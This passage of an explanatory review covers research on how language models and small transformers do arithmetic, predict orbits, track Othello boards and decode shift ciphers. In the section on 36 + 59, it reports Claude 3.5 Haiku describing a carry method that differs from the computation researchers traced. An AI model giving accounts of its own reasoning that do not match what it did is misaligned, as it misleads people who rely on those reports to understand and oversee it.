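The researchers could not find how the neurons combine two helices into one. Their best guess is that the neurons use trigonometric identities, but the evidence that the models represent numbers as helices is stronger than the evidence that they add with trigonometry. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

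### Claude's explanation of 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. The researchers, at Claude's developer Anthropic, built a partial copy of the model with easier-to-interpret units called "features" in place of neurons. They followed the connections between the features and found two parallel paths.

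One path estimated the size of the answer. Its features responded to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path determined the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated an entry in a memorized addition table, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together gave the right answer.

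When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the longer prompt, they found the same two paths as before. In their account, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through adjustments to its weights, so the description need not match the calculation.

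This is a detailed study of one sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tools give a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the feature-based copy of the model is only an approximation. But the example still shows that a correct textbook explanation is not good evidence of how a model reached its answer.

In that example the model gave its explanation after the answer, but steps that a model writes before the answer can affect the result, as they did with parity. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied carries both inside the network and in the written steps of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. A simple classifier could identify the carries in multi-digit sums from the model's activations. But when Dalton patched those activations to change a carry, the model did not give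 the answer implied by the new carry in any of 64 test pairs. A more elaborate method succeeded in only 12.5% of cases. These interventions therefore could not show that the model used the carry information in its activations as a person uses a carry.

The written carries had clearer effects. Dalton hid lines from the model by stopping it from attending to them. Hiding the line where the model applied a carry did little more harm than hiding a random line. Also hiding the line before it, where the model had worked out the carry, changed later digits significantly more often than hiding a random pair of lines. The model could apparently recover a carry from either line, but had more trouble when both were hidden. Reinforcement learning also made the written steps more useful. Dalton tested three versions of the model from successive stages of training, and all three were more accurate when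 they continued from steps written by the final version. The same model may therefore come closer to the school method when it writes out its steps than when it answers immediately.

### How general the tricks are

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active in many places besides sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it in tables of astronomical measurements, where it helped predict the minute an observation ended, and in columns of costs. It also helped predict dates in academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, the sum of 1959 and 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned a reusable piece of arithmetic rather than just memorizing particular sums.

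In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested more systematically whether three Llama models use the same neurons when a calculation is written in different formats. They presented the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and ranked the most important neurons for each format separately. The overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, keeping only a few hundred shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the support for the correct answer.

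Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model solved in code or words but failed in symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit for these formats and that failures come from how the prompt activates it.

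The 97% figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the copied activations come from late layers and from the position where the model produces its answer. They may carry the finished answer rather than help the model compute it. The experiment shows that the model delivers its answers through the same neurons in all three formats, but it gives less evidence about whether those neurons follow the same rules each time. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same rule categories in all three formats, though for most of them the categories partly overlapped.

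Llama-3-8B was not equally reliable in every format, even though it used shared neurons across them. It answered 96.9% of multiplications correctly when they were written as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. A person who can work out 12 × 14 may also misread a word problem, but is unlikely to do better when the multiplication is written in Python.

### One computation or two

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into two camps, one that finds algorithms inside models and one that finds heuristics. An algorithm here is a procedure that reaches every answer by the same steps. The two camps have studied some of the same models, since Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

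Many of their findings fit together, because the helix describes how the model represents numbers and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with that representation. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is responding to one position on the period-10 circle, and a neuron for even results is responding to one side of the period-2 circle. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 can use the part of the helix that tracks size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the responses of GPT-J's most important neurons were periodic, most often with the same periods as the helix.

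A computation can also look messy because researchers have described it in unsuitable terms. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every available frequency, whereas addition needs only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple once the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so the numbers can be ordered by exponent. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. The networks had turned multiplication into addition and then used the circular method.

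The bag of heuristics may have a hidden order of this kind, but nobody has shown that all the heuristics fit it. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron for subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, but the helix has no circle with a period of 8. Five frequencies account for almost everything the small network does, whereas researchers have not yet found the step that would join the language models' parts into one procedure. On present evidence, the two accounts largely describe the same computation, but the language models carry it out less cleanly than the word "algorithm" suggests.

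Neither account describes column addition, which works for numbers of any length. The small network can add only its 113 symbols, and the circles found in language models repeat after 100. There is some evidence that other models use more human-like steps. *Addition in Four Movements* cites studies of mid-sized models that found attention heads for routing carries, and separate stages for summing columns and passing carries along.

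### Mental arithmetic in people

A model that has to answer at once is better compared with a person doing mental arithmetic than with one doing column addition on paper. Many people would work out 36 + 59 in their heads by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. They also recall single-digit sums from memory, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, and catch mistakes by checking an answer's rough size and last digit. Someone choosing between 85, 94, 95 and 105 in a multiple-choice test could pick the right answer using the same two facts that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined, that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5.

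People and models both use shortcuts, but they differ in how many they use and how they combine them. A person usually applies one or two in sequence, can often describe them, and can fall back on working in columns when the numbers get long. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied combined hundreds of partial rules in a single pass, including some that few people would think of using in a subtraction, such as the one for multiples of 8.

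The demand for an immediate answer explains this better than a lack of training data. A carry may have to pass through every column in turn, as in 999 + 1, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to finish. It can, however, estimate the size of the answer and find the last digit at the same time. This gives transformers a built-in bias towards parallel methods, and the gradual way in which training adds rules probably strengthens it. The models' training text was full of explanations of carrying. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe the method but still did not use it, much as GPT-4o knew the properties of numbers in the number game without applying them.

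The input format may matter just as much. A model that receives 226 as one token has no columns to line up unless it first works out the digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, which reads numbers this way, must need extra steps to combine the digits. Training two otherwise identical models, one with whole-number tokens and one with single-digit tokens, would show how much of the difference from people is due to the tokens.

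## Predicting planets without learning the law of gravity

In the early 17th century the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse around the sun. His ellipses gave very accurate predictions, but they did not explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, under which two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Both accounts can predict where Mars will be next month, but only Newton's also gives the force on Mars or the path of a thrown stone.

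A network could learn to predict a planet's path using something like Kepler's ellipses, or something much messier, without learning the law of gravity. Researchers disagree about whether training a network to predict sequences gives it a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and rules that it can reuse to answer new questions. Simulated planets make a good test because researchers know the true law and can ask the network new questions.

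### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The model read the planets' x and y coordinates at intervals of one week in half of the systems and six months in the rest, and learned to predict what came next. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, which divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun) into strips about two million kilometres wide.

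The model predicted positions very accurately in systems it had not seen, with an R² (the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. One step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. After 100 steps, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. In Newton's physics, both follow from the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that predicted orbits by tracking these quantities should need only a few examples to learn to predict force.

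In the first test, the researchers gave the model the correct force at 1% of the points for the eight planets of our solar system. The model predicted the forces at the other points poorly. For comparison, the researchers gave the true state to a simple "oracle" method, which estimated each missing force from the two most similar states with a known force. The oracle did well, so 1% of the forces was enough for a learner that had the right state.

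In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on force magnitudes from about 10,000 systems, and then ran symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this on five samples of the model's predictions. In the formulas it found, r is the distance and m₁ and m₂ are the masses:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
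| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, and none contains distance and both masses. When the researchers ran the same program on the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This is a little too strong, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when the fit is poor. If the model's forces followed no compact law, symbolic regression would probably return a different meaningless formula for each sample. The table is good evidence that the model did not use Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it used a different law for each sample.

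Another objection is that the orbits may not contain enough information to determine the force. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its acceleration is the force divided by that mass, so the mass cancels out. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier star, so the path alone doesn't reveal how strong the force is. The experiments mostly allow for this. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. In the larger test, they included two correct forces from every system they tested the model on. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses. Symbolic regression then gave m₁ / e^r, which is simpler but still wrong.

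### The inductive bias probe

The model might have had trouble with force in particular. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalizes across many small tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner can do well only on the kinds of pattern it favours. A learner with a particular world model should favour patterns that depend on that world's state.

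In the simplest version, each task gives every state a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 100 labelled examples, record its answers for other inputs, and repeat this with 100 sets of labels. Because a state missing from the examples could have either label, they check whether the answers relate to one another correctly instead of scoring each one as right or wrong.

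Let φ(x) be the state that an input x leads to, and let m(x) be the model's answer to x after it has learned one of the small tasks. The probe has two measures, averaged over tasks and pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs get the same answer when they lead to the same state. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that two inputs get different answers when they lead to different states.

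As an example, take a counter that starts on square 1 of a short track and can move left or right. The moves "right, right, left" (A) and "right, left, right" (B) both leave it on square 2, while "right, right" (C) leaves it on square 3. Suppose one learner goes by the counter's square and another only by the last move. Over four tasks, their answers to A, B and C might be:

| Task | Learner that uses the square | Learner that uses the last move |
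|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

The learner that uses the square always gives A and B the same answer, so its R-IB is 1. Its answer to C differs from the other two in half of the tasks, so its D-IB is 0.5. This is the most we can expect, since two random labels match half the time. The learner that uses the last move gives A and B the same answer in only two of the four tasks, so its R-IB is 0.5. Its answer to C matches its answer to A or B in six of the eight comparisons, so its D-IB is 0.25. A learner that answered 0 to everything would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, so the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

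Orbits have no finite list of states, so the researchers trained the orbit model to predict random weighted sums of the quantities in the state. They then compared how similar the model's predictions were for each pair of orbits with how similar the oracle's were. The match was poor because the model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

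### Enough of the board to find the legal moves

The strongest opposing evidence comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so it is hard to tell which moves are legal without keeping track of the board.

Othello-GPT, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the best-known case of its kind, is a transformer trained only on sequences of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model has 25 million weights and that over 99% of its moves are legal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that it predicted legal moves even in unfamiliar branches of the game, which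 rules out simple memorization.

Researchers could also recover the whole board from the model's activations with a linear readout, which takes weighted sums of those activations. The readout worked when it coded each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. When the researchers edited this internal board, for instance by flipping one disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using the board to make its predictions.

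Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello models on 20 million games and ran the probe on them. Their transformer chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its R-IB was 0.70, about the same as for a transformer with random starting weights. Its D-IB fell from 0.84 before training to 0.62 after, which means it treated more boards as if they were the same.

The boards the transformer confused tended to have the same legal moves. On a track with five squares, the three middle squares all allow a move in either direction, so a model can predict the legal moves from each without telling them apart. Othello also has many different boards with identical legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. A model fine-tuned to output the board itself showed the same pattern. It often got some squares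 wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why a model learns to represent such squares. Training can improve the representation of a square because it helps predict the next move, or because the model can reuse it to predict later moves. The same square may also be useful at another point in a game, and what the model learns there carries over because it applies the same weights everywhere. For squares that do not affect the next legal moves, Rofin and colleagues found no measurable contribution from predicting the next move, but a positive contribution from each of the other two sources. The model therefore represents these squares better than chance, but less reliably than squares that do affect the next legal moves.

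Othello-GPT thus has much of a world model, but the accuracy of that model depends on what prediction requires. Pretraining also helped Vafa and colleagues' transformer with some new questions. When they fine-tuned it to say which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. A few wrong squares seldom change which colour has more discs, whereas the probe's random labels can depend on a single disc.

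Editing experiments also give different results in different models. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the board that a readout recovers from board-game models and the moves those models predict. The readout and the move predictions relied on almost separate parts of the internal representation.

### Why recurrent networks find state easier

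On the five-square track, all the models Vafa and colleagues trained predicted only legal moves, but their probe scores differed. The transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The other designs they tried, which all update a running state, also beat the transformer on both measures.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into its running state, which pushes it to update that state at each step. A transformer can instead look back at the whole input and work out the answer from scratch. The paper's title comes from the researchers' comparison of step-by-step updating to the induction step of a mathematical proof.

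One study measured how many training examples transformers and recurrent networks needed to learn to add a sequence of numbers modulo some number, a task whose simplest case is parity. When the training gave only the final answer, transformers learned little beyond the shortest and simplest cases, while recurrent networks learned much longer ones. Writing out steps helped the transformers a great deal. For addition modulo 5 with sequences of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it could read the whole sequence before writing the running totals, but 2 million if it had to give each total as it read the numbers. Recurrent networks needed fewer examples the second way, apparently because they struggled to recall the whole sequence after reading it.

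The transformers also tended to learn a separate solution for each sequence length. Training on sequences of 10 numbers helped little with sequences of 20, and sometimes made performance worse. A person who can keep a running total can use the same method on a longer list.

This explanation has limits, because in Othello the LSTM scored lower than the transformer on both of the probe's measures. On the question about which colour had more discs, the LSTM got 90.1% and the transformer got 95.6%. A bias towards updating a running state may help less when the state has 64 squares and one move can change a whole line of them.

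### Repairing the orbit model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit model's failure to three features of its design. They describe the remedies as inductive biases, and all three are much more general than a law of gravity.

Liu and colleagues began with spatial smoothness, which means that nearby positions should have similar representations in the model. When each coordinate is divided into 7,000 tokens, each token starts as a random list of numbers, so before training the token for 3.01 is no more like the one for 3.02 than like the one for −40. The model has to learn from examples which tokens are neighbours. In the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout of position from the tokens had an R² of 0.86. The model had learned the rough layout of space but not the fine detail, and a circular orbit came out as a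 blurred cloud of points. A model without accurate positions can hardly compute distances, or the forces that depend on them.

More data would help, but tokens are an expensive way to learn geometry. In small experiments with a point moving back and forth, the error in the learned map followed a simple formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

Doubling the number of tokens in the vocabulary (V) requires about 2.2 times as many tokens in the training data (D) to keep the map equally good. Alternatively, the model can be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, so that 3.01 and 3.02 are close from the start.

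Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A model that predicts many steps ahead uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors grow, and some of the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Tokens limit this growth because they restrict each prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues kept continuous coordinates but added random noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every size of training set.

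These two changes produced a better model of orbits, but not yet a Newtonian one. The last change was to impose temporal locality, the assumption that the next position depends only on the very recent past. In Newton's physics, two positions are enough if the time between them, Δt, is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), its gravity causes an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. A planet on a circular orbit is now at (1, 0), and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. Moving in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A model given only these two positions has to compute something equivalent to the pull of gravity, but a model given a hundred can instead fit an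 ellipse to them and predict the next position along it.

Liu and colleagues found this difference inside their models. They varied the context length, the number of past positions the model could use, and tested how well a linear readout could recover the force and the measurements of the ellipse. The approximate R² values were:

| Quantity recovered | 2 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
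| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with the long context also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Training a network to predict positions therefore doesn't favor computing forces over fitting an ellipse when the whole history is available. Shortening the context rules out the easier method of fitting an ellipse, much as a recurrent design prevents a network from rereading its input.

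The repair makes "nonsensical" a less apt word for what transformers learn about orbits. With better inputs, a transformer got at least as far as Kepler, who described orbits compactly and accurately as ellipses. But the experiment was easier than the original because it used a single planet, a single time interval and a sun whose mass never changed, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Linear readouts also can't show whether the network would use the forces on a new task, which the inductive bias probe was designed to test.

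Liu and colleagues also set the network's context length themselves. They chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two. They argue that locality is a general assumption about nature and assumes little about gravity in particular. That is fair, but researchers modeling an unknown process would not know the right length in advance, and the long-context model's more accurate predictions would lead them to choose the wrong one.

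Inductive bias explains this case well if the term covers the form of the input as well as the network's design. The original model had 20 billion tokens, so lack of data does not explain it. A person looking at dots on a chart can see which ones are close together, whereas the original model had to learn this for 7,000 separate symbols. But human perception does not lead straight to an inverse-square law, and most people shown the same dots would probably draw a curve through them.

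### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

A model can also seem to have learned the rules of a domain because the test cases resemble its training data. Bhatia (2026) demonstrated this in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid with one empty space until they are in order. He wrote each puzzle as a sequence of tokens. The first 16 gave the starting board, each later token named the tile to move, and a full stop marked the end. A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million randomly chosen boards, and a small GPT-style model learned to continue the sequences.

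The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It made the same moves as the teacher in 2,996 of 3,000 tests. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible arrangements and the training data covered about one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed when the starting board was already solved and it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

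The model's accuracy was almost perfect on typical boards and collapsed on easy ones, which is the reverse of how people learn the puzzle. The training data helps explain this. Random boards are almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training puzzles would most likely include none.

But the data did contain the easy positions in another form. Every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. Only two such boards exist, so the model must have seen at least one of them around half a million times or more. However, it had always seen them at the end of a long series of moves, never written out as a starting board. A person would see the same board either way, because how it came about makes no difference to the next move. The model did not, so in the terms of the inductive bias probe it failed to respect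 state.

The test does not show whether the model lost track of the board or tracked it correctly but chose moves that suit the start of a long solution. In either case, the training data fit at least two rules: make the best move for the current board, or do what the teacher does at this stage of a solution. Both rules fit because the data lacked easy boards, so the model's inductive bias determined which one it learned. A person would find the first rule more natural, partly because people know the goal of the puzzle.

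### From toy models to language models

These experiments show that a model can predict very accurately without having a world model. They provide less evidence about whether large language models have world models, because the orbit model was trained only on coordinates and the puzzle model only on one teacher's solutions. A large language model's training data includes physics textbooks, so it can state Newton's law without having to discover it.

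Vafa and colleagues tested three such models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not run the full probe, which requires fine-tuning a model many times, so they wrote prompts for five simulated solar systems. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and, for ten of them, an unnamed "outcome", which was the strength of the gravitational force. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin and asked for the missing outcomes. Most of the answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

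In the researchers' example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908, and multiplying the outcome by the squared distance gives 0.0212. The next known point gives the same value, so anyone who thought of the inverse-square law could fill every gap by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance. All three models could surely have stated the law if asked, so they seem to have known it without applying it, like GPT-4o in the number game.

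However, the test is too small to establish that. It covered five systems, and each answer had to contain 450 numbers, so some of the errors may have come from the amount of arithmetic rather than the choice of rule. It also had no human participants, and many people who learned Newton's law at school would not think to apply it to an unlabelled column of small numbers. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

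A newer model did much better in a different kind of test. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether models can find the laws of simulated worlds by running experiments in them. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional world. Gravity there weakens in proportion to the distance instead of its square, so reciting Newton's usual formula would have given the wrong answer. The model found the correct law, including the constant 1/(2π), and worked out that one particle's property set the strength of the pull while the other's set its resistance to being moved.

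One success doesn't show how often the model would succeed. The model may also have recognized the law from its training text, since physicists have written about two-dimensional gravity. But the task differed from the 2025 test in ways that would help a person. The model could choose what to measure, and it had to state a law instead of filling in a list of numbers.

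## Ciphers and counting: simple rules that models apply unevenly

A shift cipher moves every letter of a message the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Efmk tqdq". To decode either one, a person counts back that many places from each letter, continuing from z after a. Someone who can do this for 13 can do it for 12, and the method works whether or not the message makes sense. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, could often decode a shift of 13 but hardly ever a shift of 12.

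### Predicting failures from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, predicted failures of this kind by asking what problem had shaped the model. They compare the approach to explaining human back pain by the fact that our spines evolved for walking on four legs. A language model's main training problem is to predict the next token of internet text ("autoregression" in the title). McCoy and colleagues therefore expected three probabilities to affect its accuracy, even on tasks with only one right answer:

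- **Task probability** is how often the task appears in ordinary text. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, because forums use it to hide spoilers.
- **Output probability** is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text.
- **Input probability** is how likely the text of the question is.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule, as in the number game:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

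In a shift cipher, the likelihood P(input | output) is 1 for the correct message and 0 for every other message, so the prior P(output) should make no difference. But a neural network only approximates these likelihoods, and when several messages seem possible, the prior influences which one it produces.

In one of their test sentences, some names "were chanted for security reasons". A shift of 13 turns "chanted" into "punagrq" and "changed" into "punatrq", a difference of one letter. Suppose a model treats "punagrq" as 20 times more probable if the original word was "chanted" than if it was "changed", but treats "changed" as 100 times more probable in this sentence. The wrong word would then be 5 times more probable overall. GPT-4 answered "changed". When the researchers made likely sentences unlikely by replacing one word, GPT-4 gave the original sentence more often than the correct one.

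McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter least, because a model can often apply what it has learned to new inputs. They expected its effect to be largest when the answer depends on having seen that particular input before. As they predicted, input probability had a large effect on recalling public figures' birthdays but little or none on most other tasks.

### How GPT-4 decoded ciphers

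GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of high-probability sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% of low-probability ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was unlikely. These scores are dated, since they come from a 2023 model that answered without first writing out its steps.

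The effect of task probability was even stronger. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% for every other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in internet text, partly because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since a shift of 2 should not be harder than both 1 and 3. On one message with a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced "To be or not to be, that is the question" instead of the correct answer.

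Training data explains which shifts GPT-4 handled well, but not why it failed to extend the method to the others. Examples with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 fit at least two generalizations, a separate table of letters for each shift or one procedure that works for any shift. A person would prefer the single procedure, while GPT-4's scores look more like separate tables. Such a preference is an inductive bias, and the bias toward separate tables varied between models. Claude 3, for example, did well on some rare shifts, though it was still best at 13.

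*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to isolate a model's preference among shifts. It gives small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters, with the possible shifts as candidate answers. Because the strings contain no hidden message, they support every shift equally, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

### What reasoning training changed

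Writing out each step should help, because the model then needs to shift only one letter at a time. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested models that decoded ciphers this way. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as it would if each place counted added a chance of error. It also rose again at a shift of 13, which suggests memorization, and was higher when the decoded message was likely text. The models were therefore partly following the procedure and partly using shortcuts.

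In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. Both scores were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller than GPT-4's.

The effect of task probability had shrunk much more. Across five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1-preview scored about the same on both versions, but many scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

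The model also used more hidden reasoning on some tasks than on others, even when its accuracy was nearly the same. It formed words from the first letters of the words in a list with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens on the second letters. It also used more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely text. Some of that extra work may be sensible, because anyone who decoded a message and got nonsense would want to check it.

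Newer results on different tasks point in the same direction. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models made many errors on names when decoding two harder ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a model has to rely on the cipher itself. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts describing a general strategy improved accuracy most on uncommon shifts, possibly because the prompts explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models.

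*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Even a little reasoning raised its accuracy by about 21 points. But wording still affected accuracy when reasoning effort was set to high. In a separate test with much longer chains, the model scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on a logically equivalent wording. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of probability, because the equivalent wording was not necessarily rarer in the model's training text.

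### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the same idea by changing the rules of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 plus 62 is 100. The 7 and 2 make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then the 2, the 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. The usual answer, 89, can't be right because 9 isn't a digit in base 9.

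"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its normal form and with a changed rule. In one changed version, a programming language numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, the bishops and knights in chess swapped starting places. The models did much worse with the changed rules, and in arithmetic some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They usually still did better than chance, so they had learned something that carried over to the changed rules.

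Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the new rule, for instance by asking which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the full task than it did under the usual rule. It scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving it 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but did not close it.

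Wu and colleagues argue that a learner with the right inductive biases would learn a general concept of addition and apply it in any base. This is their answer to the objection that any learner does best on what it has practised most. They concede that the changed tasks may be slightly harder, since sums in base 9, for example, tend to have more digits.

By 2025, the better models could solve simple problems in other bases. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved every one in a small test in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025). Weaker reasoning models could still make the old mistake of treating the numbers as decimal. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows two attempts to add 66 and 50 in base 7. One gives the ordinary decimal sum, 116, as the base-7 answer. The other, much as a person might, converts the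 numbers to the more familiar decimal system as 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to the correct answer, 146.

Harder tests still reveal gaps. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compared models' accuracy on tables that contradicted well-known facts with their accuracy on true tables. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up one cell. On more complex questions, its accuracy was 10 points lower with the contradictory tables, and at the hardest level it was 19 points lower.

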